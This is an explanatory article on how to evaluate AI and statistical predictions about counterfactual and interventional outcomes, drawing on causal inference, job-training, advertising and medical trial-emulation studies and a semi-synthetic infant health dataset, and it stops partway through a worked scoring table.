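# How to evaluate an AI's predictions about outcomes that can never be observed

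## Why some outcomes can never be observed, and what that does to scoring

People usually judge a forecast by waiting to see what happens, which works for rainfall and elections. It works less well for predictions about the effects of actions, because an action that nobody takes has no result to compare with the prediction. The problems of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies such effects, now matter for AI too, because AI systems advise on decisions and forecast what each option would lead to.

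Suppose an AI system advises doctors on a patient with a serious infection. It recommends a new drug over the standard one, predicting an 80% chance of recovery on the new drug and a 60% chance on the standard drug. The doctors follow the advice and the patient recovers. The recovery gives them a little evidence about the 80% forecast but none about the 60% forecast, because nobody can observe how this patient would have done on the standard drug. Yet the recommendation depended on the gap between the two forecasts. If the true chance of recovery on the standard drug was 90%, the advice was bad, and the doctors could not learn this from the patient's recovery.

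### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe this situation with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the result a person or system would have under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Y(1) is the patient's outcome on the new drug and Y(0) is the outcome on the standard one, with 1 for recovery and 0 for death. The patient's treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational data in 1974.

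When a person could receive either of two treatments, we can observe only the outcome of the one they receive. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The school can see her test score at the end of that year, but never the score she would have had after a year of the standard programme.

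Holland saw two ways around the problem, and both need assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to assume that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that it would have stayed dark otherwise, because lamps do not normally change by themselves. They would lose that confidence if the lamp had been flickering all evening. The other way is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual, using some people to learn about Y(1) and others to learn about Y(0).

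### Three kinds of claim

An AI's claims differ in what could check them. We can check a forecast of what will happen ("this patient will be alive in thirty days") by waiting. An interventional prediction says what will happen, usually on average, if someone carries out a given action ("of patients like this one, 80% will recover if they get the new drug"). We can check it by giving the drug to such patients and counting how many recover. A counterfactual prediction says what would have happened in a particular case had someone acted differently ("this patient, who took the drug and recovered, would have died without it"). No later observation of that patient's recovery can confirm or refute it.

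Interventional and counterfactual predictions are easy to confuse because both contain an "if". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) illustrate the difference with a bet in *Causal Inference*. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. The interventional prediction is that calling heads rather than tails makes no difference, because either call wins half the time. But given that you called heads and lost, the counterfactual prediction is that calling tails would have won you $10,000. We can be sure of this only because we know how the bet works and that the call does not influence the coin. A record of a million such bets would not establish it without that knowledge.

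*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. It proves that data from one rung almost never settle questions on a higher one. Passive records do not in general reveal the effects of actions, and experiments do not in general reveal what would have happened to an individual.

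### Confounding, overlap and randomization

The same paper shows how far passive records can mislead, using an invented population in which a drug lowers survival. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. But the records make the drug look excellent, because 74% of the patients who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not.

The explanation is that a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance. The drug raises survival among resistant patients from 70% to 100% and lowers it among everyone else from 30% to 0%. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop in this population. So most people who take the drug were likely to survive without it. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises when something influences both which action people take and the outcome.

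A short formula shows where the distortion enters. Let A be the action taken, Y the outcome observed, and E an average. Then

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1] + { E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0] }.

The left side is the difference anyone can compute from the records. The first term on the right is the average effect among those who got the drug. The term in braces is how much the two groups would have differed if nobody had taken it. In the example, the groups differ by 42 percentage points, and about 28 come from the term in braces. The other 14 are a real benefit, but they went to a group unintentionally selected for being resistant. If doctors gave the drug to everyone, the benefit would become a loss.

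If the records showed who was resistant, an analyst could compare treated with untreated patients within each group, then average the differences over the population. That would give the right answer, a loss of 15 points. The method works only if the records contain everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and if cases of every relevant kind had some chance of receiving each action, a condition called overlap. If doctors had never given the drug to non-resistant patients, no analysis of the records would show how it affects such patients.

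These conditions bear on identification, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind, combined with stated assumptions, would determine the answer. Sample size is a separate problem. A small study of an identifiable quantity gives a rough estimate that improves as more patients join, but no number of patients can determine a quantity that is not identifiable. In *Challenges in Statistics*, Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) stress that identification assumptions are inherently untestable and have to come from knowledge of the subject, and they list overconfidence in these assumptions among the field's typical failures.

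A randomized trial removes much of this difficulty. When a coin toss determines who gets the drug, neither resistance nor anything else about the patient can influence the choice, including factors nobody has thought of. Apart from the drug, the two groups then differ only by chance, so the term in braces is zero on average and the simple difference between the groups estimates the average effect for everyone in the trial. But Holland pointed out that where effects vary a lot between people, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest.

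### Scoring a forecast when half the answers are missing

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and a result into a number. The most familiar is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, with the result coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. An AI that gives a patient an 80% chance of recovery scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the patient recovers and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if the patient dies.

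The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of recovery is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Reporting 50% also gives 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports r has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is smallest when r equals p.

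That guarantee needs a result. Once the doctors choose the new drug, the AI's 60% for the standard drug gets no score at all. It could have been 5% or 95% and the AI's record would look exactly the same. So a rule that rewards honesty about the chosen action gives no reason for honesty, or even for care, about the rejected one. An AI could build up an excellent Brier score over thousands of patients while consistently understating how well they would have done on the alternative, and every recommendation it made would look better founded than it was. (Matters get worse when the forecasts themselves influence which action people choose.)

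Randomization also fixes much of this problem. If a coin flip decides which drug each patient gets, the patients on the standard drug are a random sample of all the patients, so the average score of their standard-drug forecasts estimates what the average would have been if every patient had taken that drug. The same goes for the new drug. A trial can therefore score both sets of interventional predictions, even though each patient supplies a score for only one, but it cannot score a claim about both outcomes for the same patient.

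### A drug that helps nobody, or half of everybody

Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, but that is only one of many explanations that fit this result. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows this with the same arithmetic for a website that tests two designs and finds that half the visitors shown each one click. The table sets out three possibilities for the drug.

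| Kind of patient | Drug affects nobody | Drug helps half and harms half | Y(0) and Y(1) are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Recovers neither way | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Recovers only with the drug (helped) | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Recovers only without it (harmed) | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| **Recovery rate with the drug** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Recovery rate without it** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

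The trial measures only the two recovery rates in the bottom rows, which are the same in every column. A larger trial of this design would measure those rates more precisely, but it still couldn't show which column is correct. If h is the share of patients harmed, then the share helped is h plus the difference between the recovery rates. The trial determines that difference but not h. Here, the data only show that h is between zero and a half.

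Scoring has the same limitation. An AI that assumes the drug is inert would forecast a 50% chance of recovery for every patient in either arm. So would an AI that assumes the drug saves half the patients and kills the other half, if it can't tell which patients are in which half. Both would score 0.25 on every forecast, however long the trial ran.

If the second AI could pick out in advance the patients whom the drug saves, the trial could easily test its list, because everyone on it should recover with the drug and nobody on it should recover without the drug. But Kallus proves that the share of patients harmed can be identified only if, for practically every kind of patient the data distinguish, the outcome under at least one of the two treatments is certain. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs".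 Even if no marker is found that separates the helped from the harmed, the drug may still harm some patients, since the difference may lie in something nobody measured.

### Should anyone make such claims at all?

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks researchers should do without counterfactuals. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argued that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions people make about it, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. The table shows the problem. An analyst who assumes that the drug never hurts anyone will report that it harmed 0% of patients, an analyst who assumes that the two outcomes are unrelated will report 25%, and no trial of this kind can show that either is wrong. Dawid also held that counterfactual arguments are unnecessary for predicting the effects of actions. A doctor needs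 two interventional predictions, the chance that patients like hers recover with the drug and the chance that they recover without it, and should choose the option with the higher chance.

Little of this depends on notation. Richardson and Robins (2023) reformulated Dawid's theory in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* and found that it corresponds closely to an approach built on potential outcomes. The problem arises with claims about Y(0) and Y(1) together for the same person.

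Pearl replied to Dawid in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000), comparing counterfactuals to physical laws. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current, and nobody calls that metaphysics. He also took up two of Dawid's questions, "will aspirin help my headache?" and "my headache has gone; was it the aspirin?". Pearl argued that if the answer to the second question matters, it must affect some future decision, and the success of that decision tests that answer. One could follow the same people through many headaches and see whether those who recovered after aspirin once are more likely than average to benefit from it again.

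This is a fair reply for headaches. It assumes that people stay the same from one episode to the next, which we can at least partly check. But the test replaces the counterfactual claim with an interventional one, a prediction about the next headache. That replacement is impossible when there is no next episode. Bareinboim and colleagues, who build on Pearl's own framework, concede that no conceivable experiment could show whether a drug would have saved patients who died untreated. In their invented population, the drug would have saved about 2% of those patients, but they can calculate this only because they specified the whole mechanism themselves.

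In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) looks for a middle position. He argues that if a model includes every real cause and some chance remains, Y(0) and Y(1) should count as independent. For the half-and-half trial, that would mean the right-hand column of the table applies. Beckers accepts that it is very hard in practice to know that a model is complete, but he makes an important exception for systems that people have built, such as computer programs.

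Another defence of counterfactuals is that judgements of harm depend on them. On the most widely accepted definition, a decision harmed someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is the same, but with the second treatment one patient in ten dies who would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the treatment that never kills, and they note that negligence law requires proof of significant harm. Without counterfactuals, we would lose such judgements of harm and a large part of what people mean by responsibility.

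Dawid and Senn called treatment rules built on such quantities "dangerously misguided", because choosing the option with the higher chance of recovery produces the most recoveries, so any rule that chooses differently must produce fewer. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) concludes that when the outcome is death, a counterfactual rule will generally lead to more deaths.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice so long as they range over both potential outcomes and not only the one that occurs. This answers some critics' charge that the preferences are incoherent. In their example, a judge either releases an arrestee or imposes cash bail. Five in six arrestees avoid rearrest if released, and six in seven if bailed. If the two outcomes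 are independent, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of arrestees and causes it for about 12%. A judge who gives preventing a rearrest half the weight of causing one should therefore release the arrestee.

The proof of coherence seems right, but it does not answer Dawid's original complaint, as the judge's case shows. Let h again be the share harmed, here those who would be rearrested only under bail. Bail then prevents rearrest for h + 1/42. If preventing a rearrest counts half as much as causing one, bail is the better choice whenever h is below 1/42, or about 2.4%. The two rearrest rates are compatible with any h from zero to about 14%. So even with fixed values and perfect data on both rates, whether the judge should impose bail or release depends on h, which the data do not determine. An AI adviser told to weigh harm this way would have to estimate h, and we could not score that estimate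 with a trial of the usual design.

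## Job training, advertising and medicine: checking estimates against randomized trials

A randomized trial can give a trustworthy estimate of an average effect, although it cannot check claims about both possible outcomes for one person. Researchers can use such estimates to test a method that doesn't use randomization. They apply the method to a question that a trial has already answered and see how close its estimate comes to the trial's.

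In the classic version, researchers start with a finished trial and note its estimate of the average effect. They then replace the trial's control group with people from outside the trial, usually drawn from an ordinary survey. They estimate the effect again, adjusting statistically for differences between the treated people and the substitutes, and compare the result with the trial's estimate. The treated people are the same both times, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the substitutes and whatever the adjustment failed to correct.

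### LaLonde and the job-training programme

The economist Robert LaLonde made this design famous in 1986 with a study of the National Supported Work programme. The programme served Americans with very poor job prospects: women on welfare, and men who had dropped out of school or had a history of addiction or crime. Participants trained for up to a year in small groups and then got help finding an ordinary job. About half the people in the evaluation had been randomly assigned to a control group, so LaLonde had an experimental estimate to check other methods against. The programme raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

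He then replaced the controls with people from two national sources, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). Imbens and Xu (2025) reprint his results in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, and the table gives a selection in 1982 dollars.

| Method | Men, trial controls | Men, PSID | Men, CPS | Women, trial controls | Women, PSID | Women, CPS |
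|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference in later earnings | 886 | −15,578 | −8,870 | 851 | −3,357 | −3,363 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | 798 | −8,067 | −4,416 | 861 | −2,143 | −2,650 |
| Difference in earnings growth | 847 | 425 | 1,714 | 833 | 3,097 | 3,578 |
| Adjusted for all observed variables, including earlier earnings | 662 | −1,228 | −805 | 854 | 2,097 | 1,041 |

The choice of method barely changes the estimates when the trial's own controls are the comparison group, but it changes them a lot when the comparison groups come from surveys. Most of the survey-based estimates for men have the wrong sign.

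The simple differences are large mainly because most people in the surveys had steady work and no need of such a programme. Men in the trial earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the CPS men earned about $14,000 and the PSID men about $19,000. The trained men already earned $15,997 less than the PSID men in 1975, before any training. The gap in 1978 was $15,578, so nearly all of the apparent effect of training is confounding.

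Comparing growth in earnings cancels any gap between the groups that stays constant, but it still overstates the programme's effect on women. Women in the trial's control group, who got no training, earned $2,942 more in 1979 than in 1975, while the PSID women's earnings rose by only $713. An analyst who assumes that the trained women's earnings would otherwise have grown as much as the PSID women's therefore credits the programme with about $2,200 of growth that would have happened anyway. People often enter such programmes after an unusually bad spell, and their earnings tend to recover even without training.

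LaLonde also tried models that describe who joins the programme as well as what people earn. These came somewhat closer, but the estimates still ranged from −$1,333 to $213 for men and from $439 to $1,747 for women. Some of the estimates in the table are close to the truth, but an analyst without the trial could not have known which ones. Tests of how well each model fitted the data gave little help in choosing, and LaLonde warned policymakers that such evaluations "may contain large and unknown biases".

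The trial estimates used as the benchmark are also uncertain. The standard error for men is $476, so the trial is compatible with anything from a loss of about $50 to a gain of about $1,820. That range is too wide to tell a good method from a fairly good one, but it rules out a loss of $8,067.

### A better method, or a luckier sample?

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better estimates for the same programme. They used the propensity score, a person's estimated probability of being in the treated group given their recorded characteristics. An analyst can use it to keep only the survey members who resemble the trainees. Their estimates came close to the trial's, and they argued that the method worked because it used only comparable people.

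They had also changed the sample. They wanted two years of earnings from before the programme, so they kept only men with records for 1974, which left 185 of LaLonde's 297 trained men. These men had been out of work more often, and the trial's estimate for them was $1,794, more than twice the original figure. So the success could have come from the method, the extra year of data or something peculiar to these men.

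Imbens and Xu reanalyzed this sample with ten estimators, several of which use machine learning. With the full CPS group, every method except the raw difference gave a positive effect, and some estimates were close to $1,794. With the full PSID group, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

The groups overlapped poorly, since many trained men had no real counterpart in the surveys. To address this, Imbens and Xu estimated each person's probability of belonging to the trial data, dropped people with extreme probabilities, and matched each remaining trained man to one survey man. They trimmed the trial's control group by the same rule to get a new benchmark for the remaining men.

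Trimming made the methods produce similar estimates within each survey. In the CPS sample, the estimates clustered around the new benchmark of $1,911. In the PSID sample, every estimate was negative, while the benchmark was $306. The trimmed samples were small, and the differences from the benchmark were not statistically significant. But an official with only the survey data would have seen several modern methods all estimate that the programme reduced earnings. Agreement among methods shows that they are estimating the same adjusted difference between trainees and survey members, but not that this difference is the effect of the training.

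The CPS comparison got the average effect about right, but its estimates for particular kinds of men were far off. Imbens and Xu used the full sample to estimate effects for men with different characteristics, which anyone deciding who should get the training would need to know. The trial data gave effects between −$236 and $3,817. The CPS comparison gave effects between −$5,667 and $7,102, with more than a quarter of the trained men apparently harmed. Trimming helped a good deal, but the range stayed wide.

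### Looking for an effect on the past

The best warning came from a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there cannot be one. The training took place after 1975, so its true effect on 1975 earnings is zero. An analyst can run the same analysis with 1975 earnings as the outcome, adjusting only for other characteristics such as age, schooling and 1974 earnings, and check whether the estimate is also zero. LaLonde had run a version of this test himself.

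Imbens and Xu found estimates close to zero when they used the trial's controls. When they used either survey for comparison, every method gave a large negative "effect", and trimming did not remove it. Men who would later enter the programme were already earning less than survey members with similar records.

How much this counts against the main estimates is less obvious. The main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, and the placebo test can't. Perhaps those earnings capture whatever set the trainees apart, in which case the main estimate could be sound despite the failed test. Or perhaps the trainees differed in something nobody recorded, such as perseverance. The test cannot distinguish these explanations. It is a falsification test, a check that can show a method to be wrong but cannot show it to be right, and here it takes away a reason for trust without proving the estimate false. (Studies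 of flu vaccines use the same idea in the form of negative controls, outcomes or actions whose true effect is known to be zero.)

Imbens and Xu conclude that the match with $1,794 may have given researchers false confidence. They describe this pairing of sample and survey as an outlier. In LaLonde's original sample of men, modern methods still mostly give negative estimates. They also reanalyse a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which has six years of earnings from before the win and passes its placebo tests easily. So non-experimental data can look credible, and a long record of the same outcome from before the action helps.

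### Advertising: better data, same problem

LaLonde's results could reasonably be blamed on his surveys, which covered a different population and recorded only a few facts about each person. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) avoided both problems by using 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of over seven million users per experiment.

In these experiments, users in an advertiser's target audience are randomly assigned to a test group, who can be shown the ad, or a control group, who cannot. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad. The rest didn't, because they spent too little time on Facebook or because other ads won the auctions. The researchers set aside the control group and compared the test-group users who saw the ad with those who didn't, which is all an advertiser could do after an ordinary campaign. The users who saw the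 ad and those who didn't came from the same audience, and Facebook measured their behaviour in the same way.

They also had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including interests, recent activity and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond. The first of their two methods grouped users by propensity score and compared users with similar scores. The second, double machine learning, used flexible models to predict both who would see the ad and who would buy, then estimated the effect from what those predictions left unexplained. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ad raised each kind of response.

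| Response | Randomized trials | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For late steps such as purchases, the better method's median estimate is nearly five times the trials' median. Neither small samples nor a crude model can explain this gap. Gordon and colleagues argue convincingly that it is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". People who are often on Facebook are more active online generally, so they see more ads and also buy more. Facebook's auction also favours ads that the user is likely to act on, and it keeps updating its predictions during the campaign. The platform does not normally store everything that went into each auction, so anyone who later analyses the campaign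 lacks the information needed to separate the effect of the ad from the effect of being a likely buyer.

The bias was upward for Facebook's ads and mostly downward for LaLonde's men because of how people came to receive the action. The training programme selected people with poor prospects, while the ad auction selects people who were already inclined to buy. Any AI system that chooses actions based on its own predictions will have the same defect in its logs as Facebook unless it records everything it used to make each choice.

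### Medicine: copying the whole trial

Medical researchers have had more success, partly because they compare more similar people. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang, Schneeweiss and their collaborators used American insurance claims to try to reproduce 32 drug trials (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). They selected both the treated patients and the comparison patients from the claims, whereas LaLonde had taken his treated group from the trial itself.

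For each trial, they recorded who could take part, which treatments it compared, what outcome it measured and how long it followed people. They then looked for the nearest equivalent of each in the claims. They usually compared patients starting one drug with patients starting another, because people who start a treatment have more in common with each other than with people who take nothing. They matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics. They also registered each plan publicly before looking at how the patients on each drug had fared, which made it harder to adjust the analysis until it gave the expected answer.

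The correlation between the trials' results and the database results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. About two-thirds of the database estimates fell inside the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. The project then divided the trials by how closely it had been able to copy them using the claims data. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 closer copies and 0.53 for the other 16.

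Some trials show what went right and wrong. The numbers below are hazard ratios, which compare how fast an outcome occurs under two treatments. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment being tested.

| Trial | Trial result | Insurance records | How good was the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.82 | Close |
| PLATO (acute heart disease) | 0.84 | 0.92 | Treatment began in hospital, where claims do not list drugs |
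| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.13 | Trial patients had to stop their existing treatment |
| ONTARGET (blood pressure drugs) | 1.01 | 0.83 | Close |

In LEADER, matching changed the estimate a lot. Before matching, the records gave a ratio of 0.57, which would have made the drug look far more protective than it was. In IMPACT, the records showed the opposite effect from the trial, but the two studies arguably measured different things. The trial made patients stop their usual treatment on entry, which can itself cause flare-ups, while patients in ordinary care don't have to stop theirs. In PLATO, the drug seems to have started working while patients were still in hospital. The database study could include only people who survived to collect a prescription after discharge, so it missed some of the benefit.

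Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, tested this explanation on 29 of the pairs. They measured disagreement on a scale where 1 means no more than chance would produce. It fell from 1.90 to about 1.00 once they allowed for three features of the trials: treatment that began in hospital, an enforced stop to earlier treatment, and drugs whose effects take a long time to appear. Slow-acting drugs cause disagreement because patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug before it has had time to work.

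This is encouraging, because it suggests that the disagreements came less from hidden confounding than from comparing slightly different treatments. But Heyard and colleagues chose the three features from ten candidates after the results were known, with only 29 cases to explain, and they call the analysis exploratory. Wang and Schneeweiss also defined a "close" copy after the results were known. A close copy is a good sign but doesn't guarantee agreement, since ONTARGET counts as close and its two results still differ by much more than chance would explain.

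For two trials, CAROLINA in diabetes and PRONOUNCE in prostate cancer, the project registered and completed its analyses before the results were public. It predicted a ratio of 0.91 for CAROLINA, which found 0.98, and 1.35 for PRONOUNCE, which found 1.28. Nobody could have tuned these predictions to fit the results, so they are more valuable than any of the retrospective matches. But they were not very demanding tests, because neither trial found a clear difference between the treatments, and PRONOUNCE was so imprecise that any ratio from 0.59 to 2.79 would have fallen within its interval.

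Wang and Schneeweiss picked trials that looked feasible to copy, so their results are closer to a best case than a typical one. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a wider survey, covering 106 pairs of trials and copies from 49 studies. The correlation between the trials' results and the copies' results was only 0.58 overall, but it was 0.83 among the 62 closer copies. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered plan, and almost all the copies came after the original trial's results were out. Researchers whose copy failed may have decided not to publish it, so the true correlation may be lower than 0.58.

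On average, the copies in that review were hardly biased. The typical ratio of a copy's estimate to the trial's was 0.97. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which pooled 29 earlier reviews, found a median ratio of 0.92, but it also found extreme differences in 43% of comparisons. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a typical ratio near 1 doesn't show that the estimate for a single drug is accurate enough to guide a decision about it.

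### Learning from a collection of trials

All the methods so far try to estimate an effect from the records of people who did and did not receive the action. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, take a different approach to the problem they could not solve on Facebook. They treat each past trial as one example and train a model to predict a campaign's measured effect from its features. They then use the model to predict the effects of campaigns for which nobody ran a trial.

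The simplest version predicts the purchase rate of the missing control group. Suppose that in past trials, people who could not see the ad bought about 90% as often as people who could. If 2.0% of the audience buys during a new campaign, the model predicts that 1.8% would have bought without the ad, so the estimated effect is 0.2 percentage points. The full version uses many more features and a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

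One of the most useful features is the "last-click" count, which credits an ad with every purchase that follows a click on it within, say, a week. Advertisers have long misused this count as a measure of an ad's effect. Many of the buyers would have bought anyway, and on average the count overstates the true effect by about a third. In the travel business, about half the credited purchases would have happened without the ad. But campaigns with high counts tend to have large effects, so a model trained on enough trials can learn how far to discount the count. The count is useful even though it is confounded, because the trials supply the causal information and the count only has to correlate with the true effect.

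The 2026 revision of the paper tests this on 2,226 results from Meta's advertising experiments. The score is R², the share of the variation between campaigns that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The full model scored 0.88, and raw last-click counts scored 0.19. For late-stage outcomes such as purchases, an advertiser judging whether a campaign had beaten the typical return would have disagreed with the trial about 12% of the time using the model and about 19% using last-click counts.

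The full model's R² of 0.88 depends on information available only after the campaign has run: what share of the audience saw the ad, how many people bought, and how many of those purchases followed a click. When Gordon and colleagues restricted the model to what was known beforehand, such as the budget, the targeting and the type of advertiser, R² fell to 0.35. The lower figure is the relevant one for an AI that proposes an action, because the AI has to predict the action's effect before anyone carries it out. The higher figure shows how well a model can estimate what would have happened without an action, once someone has taken the action and measured the result. Such estimates are useful for checking the AI's forecasts later.

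The number of trials also matters. The full model scored 0.37 when it learned from 50 trials and 0.72 when it learned from 400. Few fields outside online advertising have hundreds of comparable experiments.

### When is a new action similar enough?

Predicting the effect of an untested campaign from tested ones depends on three assumptions. The campaign must produce the same clicks and purchases it would have produced inside a trial, which is plausible because users don't know whether they are in one. The tested campaigns must be representative of the untested ones. And the relationship between a campaign's features and its effect must stay the same.

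The last two assumptions can fail for a new action, and the usual way of testing a model can hide the failure. If researchers hold back a random tenth of their results, most of those will have closely related results in the training data, because one campaign often supplies several results, for page views, baskets and purchases, and one advertiser may run many campaigns. When Gordon and colleagues instead held back all the results from some advertisers, R² fell from 0.87 to 0.72.

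They then tested how well a model could predict results in a category it hadn't been trained on, compared with a model trained on the same number of results from within that category. For campaigns aimed at new customers, a model trained on campaigns aimed at existing customers did almost as well (an R² of 0.80 against 0.81). The gap was much larger for travel campaigns (0.56 against 0.81) and for small advertisers (0.30 against 0.86), although there were only 55 results for small advertisers. This ranking would have been hard to guess in advance, because finding new customers and winning back old ones sound like quite different tasks.

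The age of the training data made a surprisingly large difference. A model trained on 2019 campaigns scored 0.60 on 2020 campaigns, against 0.81 for a model trained on 2020 campaigns. The two sets were only months apart, since all of the experiments started between November 2019 and early March 2020. The Christmas shopping season may explain some of the drop. Even so, the drop shows that a record of accurate predictions can go out of date quickly.

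So there is no general threshold for "similar enough". What researchers can do is hold back whole groups of past trials that differ from the rest in the way the new action does, and see how much accuracy the model loses. The medical trials suggest looking beyond the obvious labels when choosing those groups. Two studies can test the same drug for the same disease and still disagree because one of them made patients stop their old treatment first. (The same care applies when researchers use trials to score language models.)

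The second assumption is especially doubtful when an AI proposes its own actions. If it considers thousands of options and recommends the one with the highest predicted effect, it will tend to pick options whose effects it has overestimated, even if its predictions are right on average across all the options. Past trials of ordinary actions would not reveal this, because nobody chose those actions by taking the AI's highest prediction.

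Gordon and colleagues suggest that platforms run small trials continuously in the background, without involving the advertisers, and add more wherever the existing trials are sparse. The same approach could work for an AI adviser if some of its recommendations were picked at random for trials, so that the tested ones were representative of the rest. This needs many recommendations of a similar kind, and people willing to let chance decide whether some of them are followed. If a proposal is the first of its kind, there are no earlier trials to check the model's estimate against, and the model's record with other actions gives little idea of how wrong the estimate could be.

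## The infant health dataset: real records with simulated outcomes

Comparing a method with a trial tests its estimate of an average effect, but rarely shows whether the method can tell who benefits most. To test predictions about individuals, researchers often simulate the outcomes. They start with real records and write formulas that generate each person's outcome under each action. They then hide one outcome from the method and use both to score its predictions. Researchers call such records semi-synthetic data. They know every true effect exactly, but only because they chose the formulas that produce it.

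### Turning a trial into a test

The best-known dataset of this kind comes from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial that began in 1985. Viadero (1990) reported in *Education Week* that the trial cost $33 million and followed 985 infants in eight American cities who had weighed 5.5 pounds or less at birth. All of them got ordinary paediatric care, and 377 chosen at random also got home visits and specialist day care. Those 377 did better than the others on cognitive tests at age three.

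In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill turned this trial into a test for methods that work without randomization. She kept 25 facts about each child and mother, such as the child's birth weight, the mother's age and whether she smoked during pregnancy. She then removed every treated child whose mother was not white, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children, 747 in all. This made the two groups differ systematically, as they might if families had chosen whether to join the programme.

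Hill replaced the real test scores with simulated ones, two for each child. In one version, which researchers call surface A, the programme adds 4 points on average whatever the child's records, so there are no individual differences to find. Surface B, which most later papers use, makes the effect vary. *PUATE* (2025) reproduces the formulas, which in simplified notation are:

average score without the programme = exp((x + a)·β)

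average score with the programme = x·β − ω

Here x is the list of facts about a child and β is a list of random weights. Each weight has a 60% chance of being zero and is otherwise between 0.1 and 0.4. The offset a is fixed, and Hill chose ω in each run so that the average effect among the treated children is 4. The computer adds random noise to each score. Researchers usually generate 100 or 1,000 versions of the dataset, each with new weights.

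The simulated scores depend only on the recorded facts and noise, so nothing unrecorded can influence both treatment and outcome. This makes the test easier than real life, so a method can do very well on the infant health data and still fail on Facebook's advertising records, where the errors came from facts that nobody had recorded.

In another way, the test is harder than Hill intended. She removed the treated counterparts of some untreated children. This mattered little for her own study, which was mainly about the average effect among the treated. Later papers mostly score predictions for all the children, so they also test how well a method predicts for kinds of children with no treated examples in the data.

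### The error for each child and the error on average

The usual score is the "precision in estimating heterogeneous effects", or PEHE. Despite the name, lower is better. For n children,

PEHE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted effect − true effect)² ].

The "true effect" here leaves out the random noise, so it is the average effect for children with the same recorded facts. PEHE therefore scores interventional predictions about very narrow groups. The table applies PEHE to four invented children and three invented sets of predictions.

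| Child | Score without programme | Score with programme | True effect | "Flat" predicts | "High" predicts | "Reversed" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 98 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 84 | 90 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 95 | 97 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 101 | 101 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| **Average** | **92.5** | **96.5** | **4** | **4** | **6** | **4** |
| **Error in the average** | | | | **0** | **2** | **0** |
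| **PEHE** | | | | **3.2** | **2.0** | **6.3** |

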